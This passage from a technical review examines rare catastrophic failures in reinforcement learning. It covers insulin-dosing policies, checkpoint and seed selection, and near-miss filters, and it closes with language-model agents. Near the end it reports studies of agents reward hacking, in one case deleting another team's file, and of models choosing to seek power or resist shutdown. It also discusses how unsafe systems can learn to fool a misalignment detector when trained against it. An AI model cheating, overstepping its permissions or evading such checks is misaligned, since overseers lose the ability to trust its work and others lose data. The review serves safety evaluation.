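| FOCOPS | −12.7 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | −10.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| CUP | −11.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | +2.0 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The shield helped in most cases. But for each of the seven algorithms that did worse with new patients, the shield's average gain across the three groups was smaller than the loss. These gains ranged from 2.6 points for CUP to 9.2 for CRPO. The risk index improved in every case except PCPO with type 1 diabetes.

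The effect on glucose variability, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, was less consistent. Variability fell for all eight algorithms in patients with type 1 diabetes. In patients with type 2 diabetes and no pump, it rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for PPO-Lag and RCPO and by more than 5 for TRPO-Lag, even though time in range improved. CRPO had the best results in this group, but the reported spread between its runs is zero, so the results may come from a single run.

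A simpler shield with fixed rules often made control worse. It gave large doses to correct high glucose, glucose then fell too far, and the meals it recommended in response raised glucose again. It did better than the predictive shield only when the underlying policy was poor, as with PCPO. The predictive shield chooses among the policy's own preferred doses, so it can't help much if all of them are bad.

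Kwon and colleagues did not measure catastrophic failures, and more time in range does not guarantee fewer of them. They also warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the predictions wrong. In the insulin study, none of the meals were announced to the policies trained from scratch. The rule for glucose below 60 would still apply, but it works only if the patient eats the carbohydrate in time.

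## Choosing a checkpoint within a training run

The checkpoints from a single training run can have very different failure rates. In the insulin study, Fox and colleagues compared three rules for choosing among the 300 checkpoints of each run from scratch, with one ten-day validation episode for each checkpoint:

| Rule | Test episodes that ended in catastrophic failure |
|---|---|
| Take the final checkpoint | Almost half |
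| Take the checkpoint with the lowest risk score in validation | Nearly a fifth |
| Discard checkpoints whose glucose fell below 30 mg/dL in validation, then take the lowest risk score | 0.07% |

Researchers typically report results for the final checkpoint instead of choosing among checkpoints. For one failure-prone adult, the average reward rose early in training but later dropped sharply several times. The drops appeared in both training and validation, so a validation episode could detect them.

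### Why a low risk score is not enough

A fatal fall in blood glucose barely changes the average risk score over a ten-day validation episode. The 45-minute fall from 140 to 5 mg/dL in the earlier example would raise that average by only 0.35. A checkpoint whose patient died could therefore still have the lowest risk score if its everyday control was slightly better.

Discarding every checkpoint that failed in validation would catch such crashes, but it would still miss many dangerous checkpoints because a single episode is a weak test. Adding episodes strengthens the test only slowly. Yun and colleagues used ten, and even ten episodes without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%.

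Near misses are more frequent than failures, so they provide more information in the same amount of time. Glucose has to fall past 30 mg/dL (a near miss) before it reaches 5 (a failure), and it often stops falling in between.

For example, suppose half of the checkpoints are dangerous. They fail in 20% of ten-day episodes, and glucose falls below 30 in 80%. The other half fail in 0.05% of episodes, and glucose falls below 30 in 2%. A checkpoint picked at random would fail in about 10% of episodes on average. The table shows the average failure rate of the checkpoints that remain after each kind of filter.

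| Validation episodes per checkpoint | Discard after a failure | Discard after a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.22% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.05% |

The near-miss filter works better with three episodes than counting failures does with ten. With ten episodes, the filter also discards 18% of the good checkpoints, but this matters little when there are many checkpoints to choose from.

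Fox and colleagues used only one validation episode per checkpoint and still reached 0.07%, so their dangerous checkpoints must have been easier to recognise than those in the example. Perhaps nearly all the dangerous checkpoints let glucose fall below 30, or the safe ones also had better risk scores.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement depended on using near misses. A failure rate of nearly a fifth could mean that all 90 chosen policies failed occasionally, or that about 17 of them failed in every episode. If those 17 or so policies always failed, discarding checkpoints that failed in validation would have worked almost as well. Fox and colleagues do not report testing that simpler filter.

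The filter can't help if no checkpoint is safe, which is probably why it did not prevent the high failure rates early in training from scratch.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold should be one that dangerous checkpoints usually cross during validation and good ones usually don't. In the insulin study, a threshold of 70 mg/dL would be too strict, because the chosen policies typically spent nearly two hours of each ten-day episode below that level. A threshold of 5 mg/dL would count only failures.

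The near-miss rate can also rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose policy A lets glucose fall below 30 in 10% of episodes, but one in 100 of these lows ends in failure. Policy B lets it fall that low in 1% of episodes, but half of these lows end in failure. The filter favours B, although B fails five times as often as A (in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 0.1%). A designer with a simulator can check for this by running a few checkpoints for thousands of episodes and comparing their near-miss rates with their failure rates.

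Driving researchers use near misses for the same reason. Collisions are rare in short simulations, so the highway-merging experiments in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measure how close the car comes to other vehicles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes studies that extrapolated from extreme near misses to the probability of a collision. Their results were consistent with traffic statistics and required much less driving than conventional tests, but they depended heavily on how danger was measured.

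*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) concludes from a review of 56 sources that no single measure suits every situation. When one car follows another, a useful measure is the time until they would collide if neither changed speed. When paths cross, researchers can measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it, but only after the event.

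The signal must also be measurable. The glucose sensor reports only values from 40 to 400 mg/dL, so a filter with a threshold of 30 mg/dL needs the true glucose level, which only the simulator provides. With a real patient, the designer would need a higher threshold.

A policy can also avoid near misses by doing nothing useful. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) gives the example of a driving benchmark where a policy that never moves has no collisions but is not safe. Checkpoint selection therefore has to combine the filter with a measure of performance.

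### What the insulin rule missed

Even with the rule, the fine-tuned policies' failure rate rose from zero to 0.5% when the choice was limited to the first five rounds, and was 0.22% when all 50 were available. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not minimise catastrophic failures.

Checkpoints that pass the filter are ranked only by risk score, so the rule selects one with slightly better everyday control over a safer one. Picking the lowest of many scores can also favour lucky checkpoints. For example, a policy that gives large doses may look excellent over ten days in which the patient skips no important meals.

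A designer can instead set a minimum level of performance and choose the safest candidate that meets it. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator and benchmark for steering ships, includes such a rule for choosing among 11 settings of a method. The rule keeps the settings whose main score is at most half a percentage point below a baseline, then selects the one with the lowest collision rate. For insulin, the designer could replace the collision rate with the rate of near misses over several validation episodes.

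This approach sacrifices little performance if many checkpoints perform about equally well. The ship benchmark provides some evidence that they do. Its developers selected checkpoints once using episodes from October and once using the test episodes themselves. For one method, both selections picked the same checkpoint in only 4 of 12 runs, but across six methods, the choice of checkpoint changed the main score by only 0.13 percentage points on average. The final checkpoints did worse, apparently because performance declined late in training.

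*RACE* (2026) presents a method that aims to rank a robot policy's checkpoints by success rate without running new episodes. It scores each checkpoint by its predictions on recorded successful episodes. Successful episodes may contain few of the situations that lead to rare failures, so the score is unlikely to distinguish a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes from one that never fails.

### Choosing among 50 humanoid checkpoints

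If a task has no useful near-miss signal, testers can concentrate on dangerous situations instead. Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose among 50 checkpoints of the humanoid agent, spaced evenly over training except for the early part. They estimated each checkpoint's failure rate with importance sampling and chose the checkpoint with the lowest estimate.

Random testing was much less informative, leaving 36 of the 50 checkpoints tied with no failures. If 500,000 random episodes were divided equally, each checkpoint would get 10,000. A checkpoint that fails once in 110,000 episodes would then have no failures 91% of the time, and one that fails ten times as often would still have none 40% of the time. Guided testing quickly revealed failures in the weaker checkpoints, and the policy chosen this way averaged more than three times as many episodes before failing.

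Uesato and colleagues ran each checkpoint for 160,000 random episodes to measure its true failure rate. These episodes, 8 million in total, took 231 days of processor time. Reliability did not rise steadily with training, and the final checkpoint would have been a poor choice. They suggest that failures were too rare during training for the algorithm to reduce them effectively.

Even this test was small for measuring the failure rates of the best checkpoints. A checkpoint that fails once in 110,000 episodes would average about 1.5 failures in 160,000 episodes, and would have none 23% of the time. Some of the apparent differences between good checkpoints may therefore be due to chance.

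### How one update can ruin a policy

Neighbouring checkpoints can differ sharply because even a single training update can ruin a policy. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, tested this on 600 policies for simulated walking robots. The policies came from three algorithms, with 20 training runs each and ten checkpoints per run. The test had three steps:

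1. Make 1,000 copies of a policy.
2. Give each copy one more training update, each with a different random batch of data.
3. Run each copy from the same starting state for up to 1,000 steps, with no randomness in the policy or the environment.

Any difference in return therefore came from the update. A copy counted as collapsed if it earned less than half of the most common return. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of the copies collapsed, while other policies with a similar average return had few or no collapses.

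The collapses were sudden. A failing copy earned reward at almost the same rate as a successful one until it made a misstep and fell over or got stuck. In one comparison of two policies for a hopping robot, the policy that collapsed more often had a curved gait that was sometimes faster, while the more stable policy kept the robot upright.

Using the final checkpoint is therefore risky. If 10% of updates lead to a collapse, the last update has a one-in-ten chance of producing a bad policy, however good the policy was just before. The training loss may not reveal the collapse. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) reports that small changes to the weights of policies trained to imitate an expert could greatly change their rewards while hardly changing the loss.

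The 10% is a share of updates, not episodes. The test had no randomness, so a collapsed copy would fail every time from that starting state. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies with few collapses may also cope better with unexpected disturbances in use, but they did not measure this in their experiment. Testers could check by making small random changes to a checkpoint's weights and comparing near-miss rates between the altered copies and the original in disturbed episodes.

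The training algorithm also affects how much a policy's weights can change before it loses the task. Evolution strategies train a policy by testing many randomly altered copies and moving it towards those that do well. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), the weights of policies trained this way could change 2.2 to 5.7 times as much as those of PPO policies, depending on the definition of losing the task.

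### Steering training towards stable policies

A stable policy may be close to an unstable one. Rahn and colleagues gradually blended the weights of pairs of checkpoints. When both checkpoints came from the same run, the return almost never collapsed along the way, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. It collapsed far more often when the checkpoints came from different runs.

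Ordinary training does not necessarily find the stable policy, so Rahn and colleagues added a test before each update. They applied many further random updates to the old policy and to the proposed one, ran the resulting policies, and calculated the average return of the worst 10% in each group, which is a CVaR over updates instead of episodes. They rejected the proposed update if its CVaR was too far below the old one. After 40 updates, the share of collapses had fallen more than in ordinary training. Minimising the share of collapses directly would be a mistake, because a policy that always performs badly has no higher return to fall from.

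*Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (2025) describes a simpler method that compares performance before and after an update and then accepts, rejects or blends the change. The method reduced collapses, but comparing a few episodes would not detect a small rise in the failure rate.

Both methods require extra test episodes during training. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, try to avoid this cost by using the critic. In their version of PPO, the critic predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. They then calculate two statistics of that distribution:

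skewness = E[(Z − μ)³] / σ³

kurtosis = E[(Z − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here Z is the return, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much extreme outcomes affect it. The policy that earns −1,000 once in 1,000 episodes and 100 otherwise has a kurtosis of about 998, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

PPO makes an action more or less likely according to its advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. Jabs and colleagues subtract one of the two statistics, multiplied by a weight w. With kurtosis, the new advantage is

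A − w × kurtosis.

They trained policies for four simulated robots, with ten training seeds each. The table shows the standard deviation of returns after one more update, so lower numbers mean more stable policies. "Rejection" is the method of Rahn and colleagues.

| Robot | PPO | Rejection | New critic, no penalty | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
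| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75% for Hopper and Walker2D and by 27% for Ant, with average returns similar to PPO's. For HalfCheetah it increased the spread by 56%, and ordinary PPO was the most stable method.

Jabs and colleagues attribute this to the critic. They expected PPO to be stable when the critic's estimates correlate with the actual returns. That correlation was highest for HalfCheetah, at 0.74, compared with about 0.5 for both Ant and Hopper and 0.20 for Walker2D. However, the penalty helped Hopper far more than Ant despite their similar correlations, and four robots are too few to establish a pattern.

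It is also unclear why the penalty works. In the printed formula it depends only on the state, so it lowers the advantage of every action in that state equally, which has no effect on average in a standard policy gradient. The benefit may come from other parts of PPO, such as its limit on the size of each policy change, or the code may differ from the formula. The skewness penalty instead raises the advantage in states where a rare failure is possible, because it subtracts skewness, which rare failures make negative (about −32 in the example).

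The experiments measured the spread of returns but not the failure rate. The critic represents each distribution with only 51 quantiles. Like Luo and Delage's network, it could therefore miss a failure that has a one in 1,000 chance of happening until the agent reaches a state where failure is much more likely.

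## Choosing among runs with different random seeds

Even the best checkpoint of a bad training run may be dangerous. Two runs with the same code, reward and environment can produce policies with very different failure rates just because their training seeds differ. If training is cheap enough, a designer can train several policies and keep the safest:

1. Train several runs that differ only in their training seed, and choose a checkpoint from each.
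2. Run the chosen checkpoints on new validation episodes, using the same environment seeds for all of them so that no run wins by getting easier episodes.
3. Discard the runs that fail, or come close to failing, too often. Rank the rest by performance.
4. Keep the best run and estimate its failure rate on fresh test episodes.

If the kept run does badly in the final test, the designer needs new test episodes before trying the runner-up.

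### The best of three insulin policies

Fox and colleagues trained three policies for each virtual patient with each method, and their main results average over all three. They point out that it would make more sense to pick one in a real application, so they also reported results for the run that did best in validation.

| Method | Median risk score, all runs | Median risk score, best runs | Failure rate, all runs | Failure rate, best runs |
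|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 6.50 | 6.39 | 0.07% | 0.00% |
| Fine-tuned from another patient | 6.83 | 6.57 | 0.22% | 0.13% |
| With meal doses | 4.24 | 3.71 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The best runs account for 3,000 of the same 9,000 test episodes. The policies trained from scratch failed about 6 times in all 9,000 episodes and not at all in the best runs. The fine-tuned policies failed 20 times in total and 4 times in the best runs.

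A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how easily chance could produce these results. If the choice of run had nothing to do with safety, each failure would have a one-in-three chance of belonging to a kept run. The kept runs would then avoid all six failures with probability

(2/3)⁶ ≈ 9%,

and they would have four or fewer of the 20 failures about 15% of the time. Taken together, the two methods had 4 of their 26 failures in the kept runs, and chance would produce a result at least that good about 4% of the time.

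Clustering weakens this evidence. If the six failures came from two bad runs on different patients, a random choice would avoid both runs 44% of the time. If the 20 failures came from five bad runs on different patients, with four failures each, a random choice would keep at most one of those runs 46% of the time.

Zero failures in 3,000 episodes is also weak evidence that a run is safer than average. It rules out only failure rates above 0.1%, and the average over all the runs was already 0.07%. Fox and colleagues caution that their tests can miss failures.

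It is also unclear why the choice among the three runs would have made much difference to safety. The near-miss filter had already screened the checkpoints within each run, so the choice depended mainly on the risk score in one ten-day episode, which is weak evidence about rare failures. However, the best fine-tuned runs spent less time below 70 mg/dL (a median of 0.80%, compared with 1.04% for all runs), so the choice may have favoured somewhat more cautious dosing.

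### When choosing a run helps

Selection works best when a few runs are much worse than the others and validation is long enough to expose them. The table gives results for ten runs, nine of which fail once in 10,000 episodes. The designer keeps the run with the fewest validation failures and breaks ties at random.

| Failure rate of the tenth run | Validation episodes per run | Chance that the tenth run shows no failure | Chance of keeping it | Average failure rate, random choice | Average failure rate, after selection |
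|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.004% | almost zero | 0.109% | 0.010% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 37% | 4% | 0.109% | 0.047% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% | 4% | 0.019% | 0.014% |

With 1,000 validation episodes per run, a run that fails once in 100 episodes almost always fails during validation, and the average failure rate falls to about a tenth of its previous value. A run that fails once in 1,000 episodes gets through validation without a failure 37% of the time. When this happens, the designer still usually keeps one of the nine better runs because there are more of them.

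Runs that fail constantly are the easiest to discard. Some of the constrained policies that Yun and colleagues trained broke the safety rule in every episode, so a single validation episode would have exposed them. Running the policy is a more dependable check than looking for warning signs during training. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that training can settle on a poor policy without any such sign.

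Selection can't make the kept policy safer than the best run available. In the table, more validation would never bring the average below 0.01%. Selection also can't remove a failure that every run shares. All three policies trained from scratch for one virtual adolescent gave no insulin, so even the best of them left that patient untreated. The cause of a shared failure is probably in the reward, the training situations or the available actions, which don't change with the seed.

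### How much runs differ

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) separated two risks that an average over runs and episodes combines. Their "risk across runs" is the average final performance of the worst training runs (the CVaR). They applied the same formula to the episodes of one finished policy to measure how bad its worst episodes are. Picking the best run reduces only the risk across runs.

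One study trained five algorithms on standard simulated robots, with 30 runs per algorithm and task. Soft actor-critic and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equal, but soft actor-critic was more reliable on every measure taken during training. Both did relatively poorly on the reliability measures for finished policies. A designer can therefore learn little from an algorithm's median score about how many runs to train or how safe the chosen policy will be.

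An average over a few training runs can be misleading. In a newer study, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms on eight simulated tasks, with 20 training seeds each, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average final score. The interval was about ±90% of the average with two runs, ±40% with three, and ±22% with five. These figures combine reward and cost, neither of which measures rare failures.

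On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar results. A designer who trained only those three could have concluded that the seed hardly mattered. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30% with 20 runs, because a run occasionally learned nothing useful.

In a separate driving study, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured dangerous episodes directly, counting an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded four times the budget. They trained ten policies in the densest traffic using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and tested each on 50 episodes. The catastrophe rate ranged from 14% to 60% across these policies, and from 6% to 36% across five runs in lighter traffic.

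A seed that once produced a safe policy does not reliably produce another. In the lighter traffic, training seed 789 gave the safest of the five ordinary runs, but it gave the most dangerous run of a variant that added a reward based on camera images. Tetteh and Fleming also trained the variant a second time with the same effective settings. In dense traffic, the overall catastrophe rates on the four seeds shared by both sets of runs differed by 11.5 percentage points. A designer should therefore save the chosen policy's weights rather than rely on recreating it from its seed.

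As with checkpoints, the run that looks safest may have produced a policy that does little. On a simulated racetrack that none of the trained policies learned to complete, one run had an average cost of only 0.1 over 20 episodes but a negative return.

In some tasks, runs differ much less. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs that trained an agent to develop machine-learning software, all from the same starting checkpoint. The runs succeeded on 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8% of familiar tasks, so choosing the best would gain about half a percentage point over the average. Runs that share a trained starting point may have less room to diverge, but runs with similar success rates may still differ in their rare failures.

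According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), a designer needs fewer runs to find the best agents when the spread between runs is low. Finding the best agent also brings less benefit in that case.

Before choosing, a designer should check that the runs differ by more than the measurement error. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026), a study of dosing in early drug trials, the rate of correct selections ranged from 53.8% to 58.1% across five training seeds, a range larger than the test's estimated sampling error.

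*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) made the same check for robot arms that learned by imitation. In one setting, four training seeds produced policies that failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 episodes, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. In the episodes that did start, the policies' success rates were statistically indistinguishable. No seed was consistently better across different numbers of demonstrations.

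### Why the winner looks safer than it is

The run with the best validation result is usually both better and luckier than average. The luck does not carry over to new episodes, so the run's validation result overestimates how well it will perform on them.

If ten runs all fail in 0.3% of episodes, each has a 5% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 validation episodes, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will show none. The designer would keep that run and, using the usual zero-failure bound, claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.3%. With ten runs to choose from, that claim can be wrong 40% of the time instead of 5%.

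One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error among the ten runs. The upper bound after n episodes without a failure is then

ln(10/0.05) / n ≈ 5.3/n,

or 0.53% after 1,000 episodes. The alternative is to test the winner on fresh episodes, where the ordinary bound of 3/n applies.

Choosing the run with the best average score also tends to overstate how good that run is. If three equally good runs have independent measurement errors of the same typical size, the top-scoring run will look about 0.85 standard errors better than it is. With ten runs, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors.

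The driving study gives an idea of the size of this effect. The ten ordinary runs in dense traffic had an average catastrophe rate of 31.6%, and the best had 14%. If the 50 episodes per run were independent, chance would account for about a quarter of the variance between runs, and the best run's true rate would probably be about 18%, a quarter of the way from 14% to the average.

Choosing the best of only three of these runs would lower the rate from 31.6% to about 22% on the episodes used for the choice, and to perhaps 24% on new ones. The gain is still substantial, but it comes from a task where catastrophes are common enough to tell the runs apart with 50 episodes.

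### Making validation more informative

Harder conditions can reveal differences between runs sooner. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using them to choose policies for a robot arm. Some seeds produced policies that turned a peg around by dropping it above a hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but required precise timing and was prone to failure on the real robot.

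The researchers therefore trained several policies with different seeds, added random noise to the policies' actions in simulation, and kept the policy that succeeded most often. They report that success under noise correlated well with performance on the real robot, but they give no figures. Their work is therefore a useful precedent for the method but weak evidence of how much it helps.

Noise helps by making failures more frequent. If it raised all failure rates a hundredfold, a run that normally fails once in 1,000 episodes would fail once in 10 noisy ones, and a run that normally fails once in 10,000 would fail once in 100. A hundred noisy episodes would then nearly always show which run is safer. The ranking holds in ordinary use only if noise exposes the same weaknesses, and a policy that copes well with noisy actions may still mishandle a skipped meal.

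Designers can also save episodes by testing the worse runs for less time. If nine runs fail once in 100 episodes and a tenth fails once in 10,000, giving each of them 1,000 episodes takes 10,000 in total. Ending each run's test at its first failure, or at 1,000 episodes if it hasn't failed, takes about 1,850 on average. Keeping the run that lasts longest then selects the tenth run about 97% of the time.

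*Best arm identification in rare events* (2023) presents a more general method for choosing the best of several options when the outcomes that matter are rare. It simplifies an existing algorithm for dividing samples among the options. The simplified version computes its decisions 6 to 12 times faster but needs 1% to 13% more samples. For policies whose episodes are slow to simulate, the extra samples could take more time than the faster computation saves.

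### Selecting with a test or training on it

A designer with a good test for dangerous policies could also add it to the reward, so that training favours policies that pass. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay about detecting AI systems with goals their developers did not intend, argues that this would ruin the test.

In the essay's example, 10% of training attempts produce a safe system. The test passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, but a small change to an unsafe system's weights is enough to make it pass. If the developers leave the test out of training and keep trying until a system passes, that system has a 50% chance of being safe, because an average of 9 safe and 9 unsafe systems would pass out of every 100 attempts. If they train on the test instead, unsafe systems will probably learn to pass without becoming safe, and the chance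 of getting a safe one stays near 10%.

The essay compares this to looking for a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find one, but offering a million pounds for the translation may attract a person who just looked it up.

The number of runs also limits how far selection can exploit a flawed test. Choosing one of k runs can make any type of policy at most k times as likely as it was in a single run. If one run in 1,000 produces a dangerous policy that passes the test, the best of ten runs will be such a policy at most 1% of the time. Training against the test has no comparable limit, because it can adjust the weights thousands of times in whatever direction improves the result.

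This favours the near-miss filter in the insulin study. The reward included no special penalty for falling below 30 mg/dL, so training did not specifically push the policies to keep glucose just above that level. The risk score is a less independent selection measure because training had already optimised it.

The benefit of selection depends on how good the test is and how many attempts are safe to begin with. In the essay's example, if 1% of attempts are safe and safe systems are twice as likely to pass as unsafe ones, selection raises the chance of safety to only 2%. The calculation also assumes separate attempts based on randomly chosen training ideas. Runs that differ only in their seed have much more in common, so they are more likely to share a flaw.

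*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, disputes that selection is always the better use of a test. By Bayes' rule,

odds of safety after passing = odds before the test × P(pass if safe) / P(pass if unsafe).

Training on the test usually makes the last ratio worse, but it may also improve the odds that a system is safe before it is tested. If training raised the share of safe systems from 10% to 60%, the result would be better than the 50% from selection, even if every system then passed and the test became useless.

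The reply also points out that discarded runs cost money. In the essay's example, 18% of systems pass, so the developers would train between five and six on average to get one that passes. The reply recommends using the failures to learn which training methods are bad, instead of just trying again. It suggests using some tests in training and holding others back for selection. For insulin, a designer could penalise one kind of near miss in the reward and use a different warning sign to choose among the runs.

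### More runs or more validation

In the insulin study, a training run from scratch took 6,000 simulated days, and validating its 300 checkpoints took another 3,000, for a total equal to 900 ten-day episodes. A fine-tuned run took only 1,500 days, or 150 episodes. These figures exclude the time spent updating the networks, so a new run takes even more computation than they show.

Running another 100 validation episodes on each of a patient's three chosen checkpoints would have taken a third as much simulation as training one more policy from scratch.

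The best use of extra computation depends on what is likely to go wrong. In the next table, half of all runs fail once in 100 episodes and the other half once in 10,000. A new run takes as much computation as 900 episodes, and the designer again keeps the run with the fewest validation failures.

| Training runs | Validation episodes per run | Extra cost, in episodes | Average failure rate of the kept policy |
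|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | none | 0.30% |
| 4 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.28% |
| 3 | 400 | 900 | 0.14% |
| 3 | 833 | 2,200 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 400 | 2,200 | 0.09% |

With 100 validation episodes per run, adding episodes helps more than adding runs, because 100 episodes often fail to expose a bad run. With 400 episodes per run, the main remaining risk is that all three runs are bad, which happens one time in eight. A fourth run halves that risk, while more validation does not reduce it.

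Validation takes an even smaller share of the simulation steps when training is long. Tomilin and colleagues trained each policy for 500 million steps and tested it on 128 episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode, the test took less than 0.03% as many steps as the training. Testing on 10,000 episodes instead would have added only about 2% to each run's simulation steps.

Both options quickly become impractical outside a simulator. Training three insulin policies from scratch would take about 50 years of data from the same patient, and even fine-tuning three would take more than eight years.

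## Rare failures in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes text piece by piece, and an agent built on one can also run programs, edit files and search the web. The prompt and everything after it form the observation, each new piece of text or command is an action, and an episode is one answer or one task. Developers first train the model to predict existing text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from software tests, a model of human preferences, or another language model that grades the answer.

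A failure rate measured for a language model applies only to questions like those in the test, because nobody can specify what people will ask. The insulin simulator, by contrast, can generate any number of typical days because its designers specified how patients eat.

The simulator also records glucose as a number, whereas a person or another model has to judge whether an agent cheated or an answer was harmful. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark in which coding agents can easily cheat, reports that a model judge was highly effective in clear cases, but measuring rare failures requires more precision. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models label the same 107,035 coding episodes, and the labels agreed on 95.9%. They disagreed on the other 4.1%, which is 41 times a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless episodes, a model that fails in 1 of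 every 1,000 episodes will seem to fail in about 1.1%, and about ten out of eleven flagged episodes will be false alarms.

Language models also answer billions of queries a day, so a failure that occurs once in a million answers would happen thousands of times a day. Ruling out such a rate with random tests would take three million answers without a failure. Researchers can train ten small models with different seeds and keep the safest, but the largest models are too expensive to train that many times.

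### Forecasting failures from a small test

An ordinary test records one answer to each query, and the result is yes or no. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information by estimating how likely each query is to produce a bad answer, even if it has never produced one. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a few hundred queries from the same source as the future ones.
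2. For each query, estimate the probability p of a bad answer. The tester can sample many answers, or calculate the probability that the model gives to one particular bad answer.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n queries.

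Solving for the score and converting it back to a probability gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. (The sign of b in the paper's first formula contradicts the paper's equation for the line.) The line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with the sample's size. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies ln p by the same factor.

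For example, suppose the top 1% of test queries have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a bad answer, and the top 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The exponent of ten goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds.

| Number of queries | Chance of a bad answer from the riskiest query | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
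| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

If the same line described all the queries, the average failure rate would be about 1.3 per million answers. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, but a million uses would have a 74% chance of at least one. About 70% of the failures would come from the riskiest one in 5,000 queries, and the test would probably include none of those.

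Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

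They then used multiple-choice questions and 100,000 different sets of instructions to test whether a model would choose actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Forecasts of how often the instructions would lead to such a choice were off by a factor of about 11 on average. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does as an agent.

A forecast within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is a test that finds nothing. But the forecast is based on ten numbers, and the deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. The method also requires the tester to name the bad behaviour in advance, and it assumes that future users will ask the same kinds of questions, although people who want harmful answers will adapt.

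### How often agents cheat

Most published failure rates for language-model agents are for reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward through a loophole instead of doing the task as intended. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was using. Among 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

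Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, so the estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs, which are far too few to detect cheating at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

As with the insulin patients, failures may be clustered in ways the average doesn't show. A rate of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats 20% of the time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others. That would be easier to find and fix than a rare failure in every kind of task.

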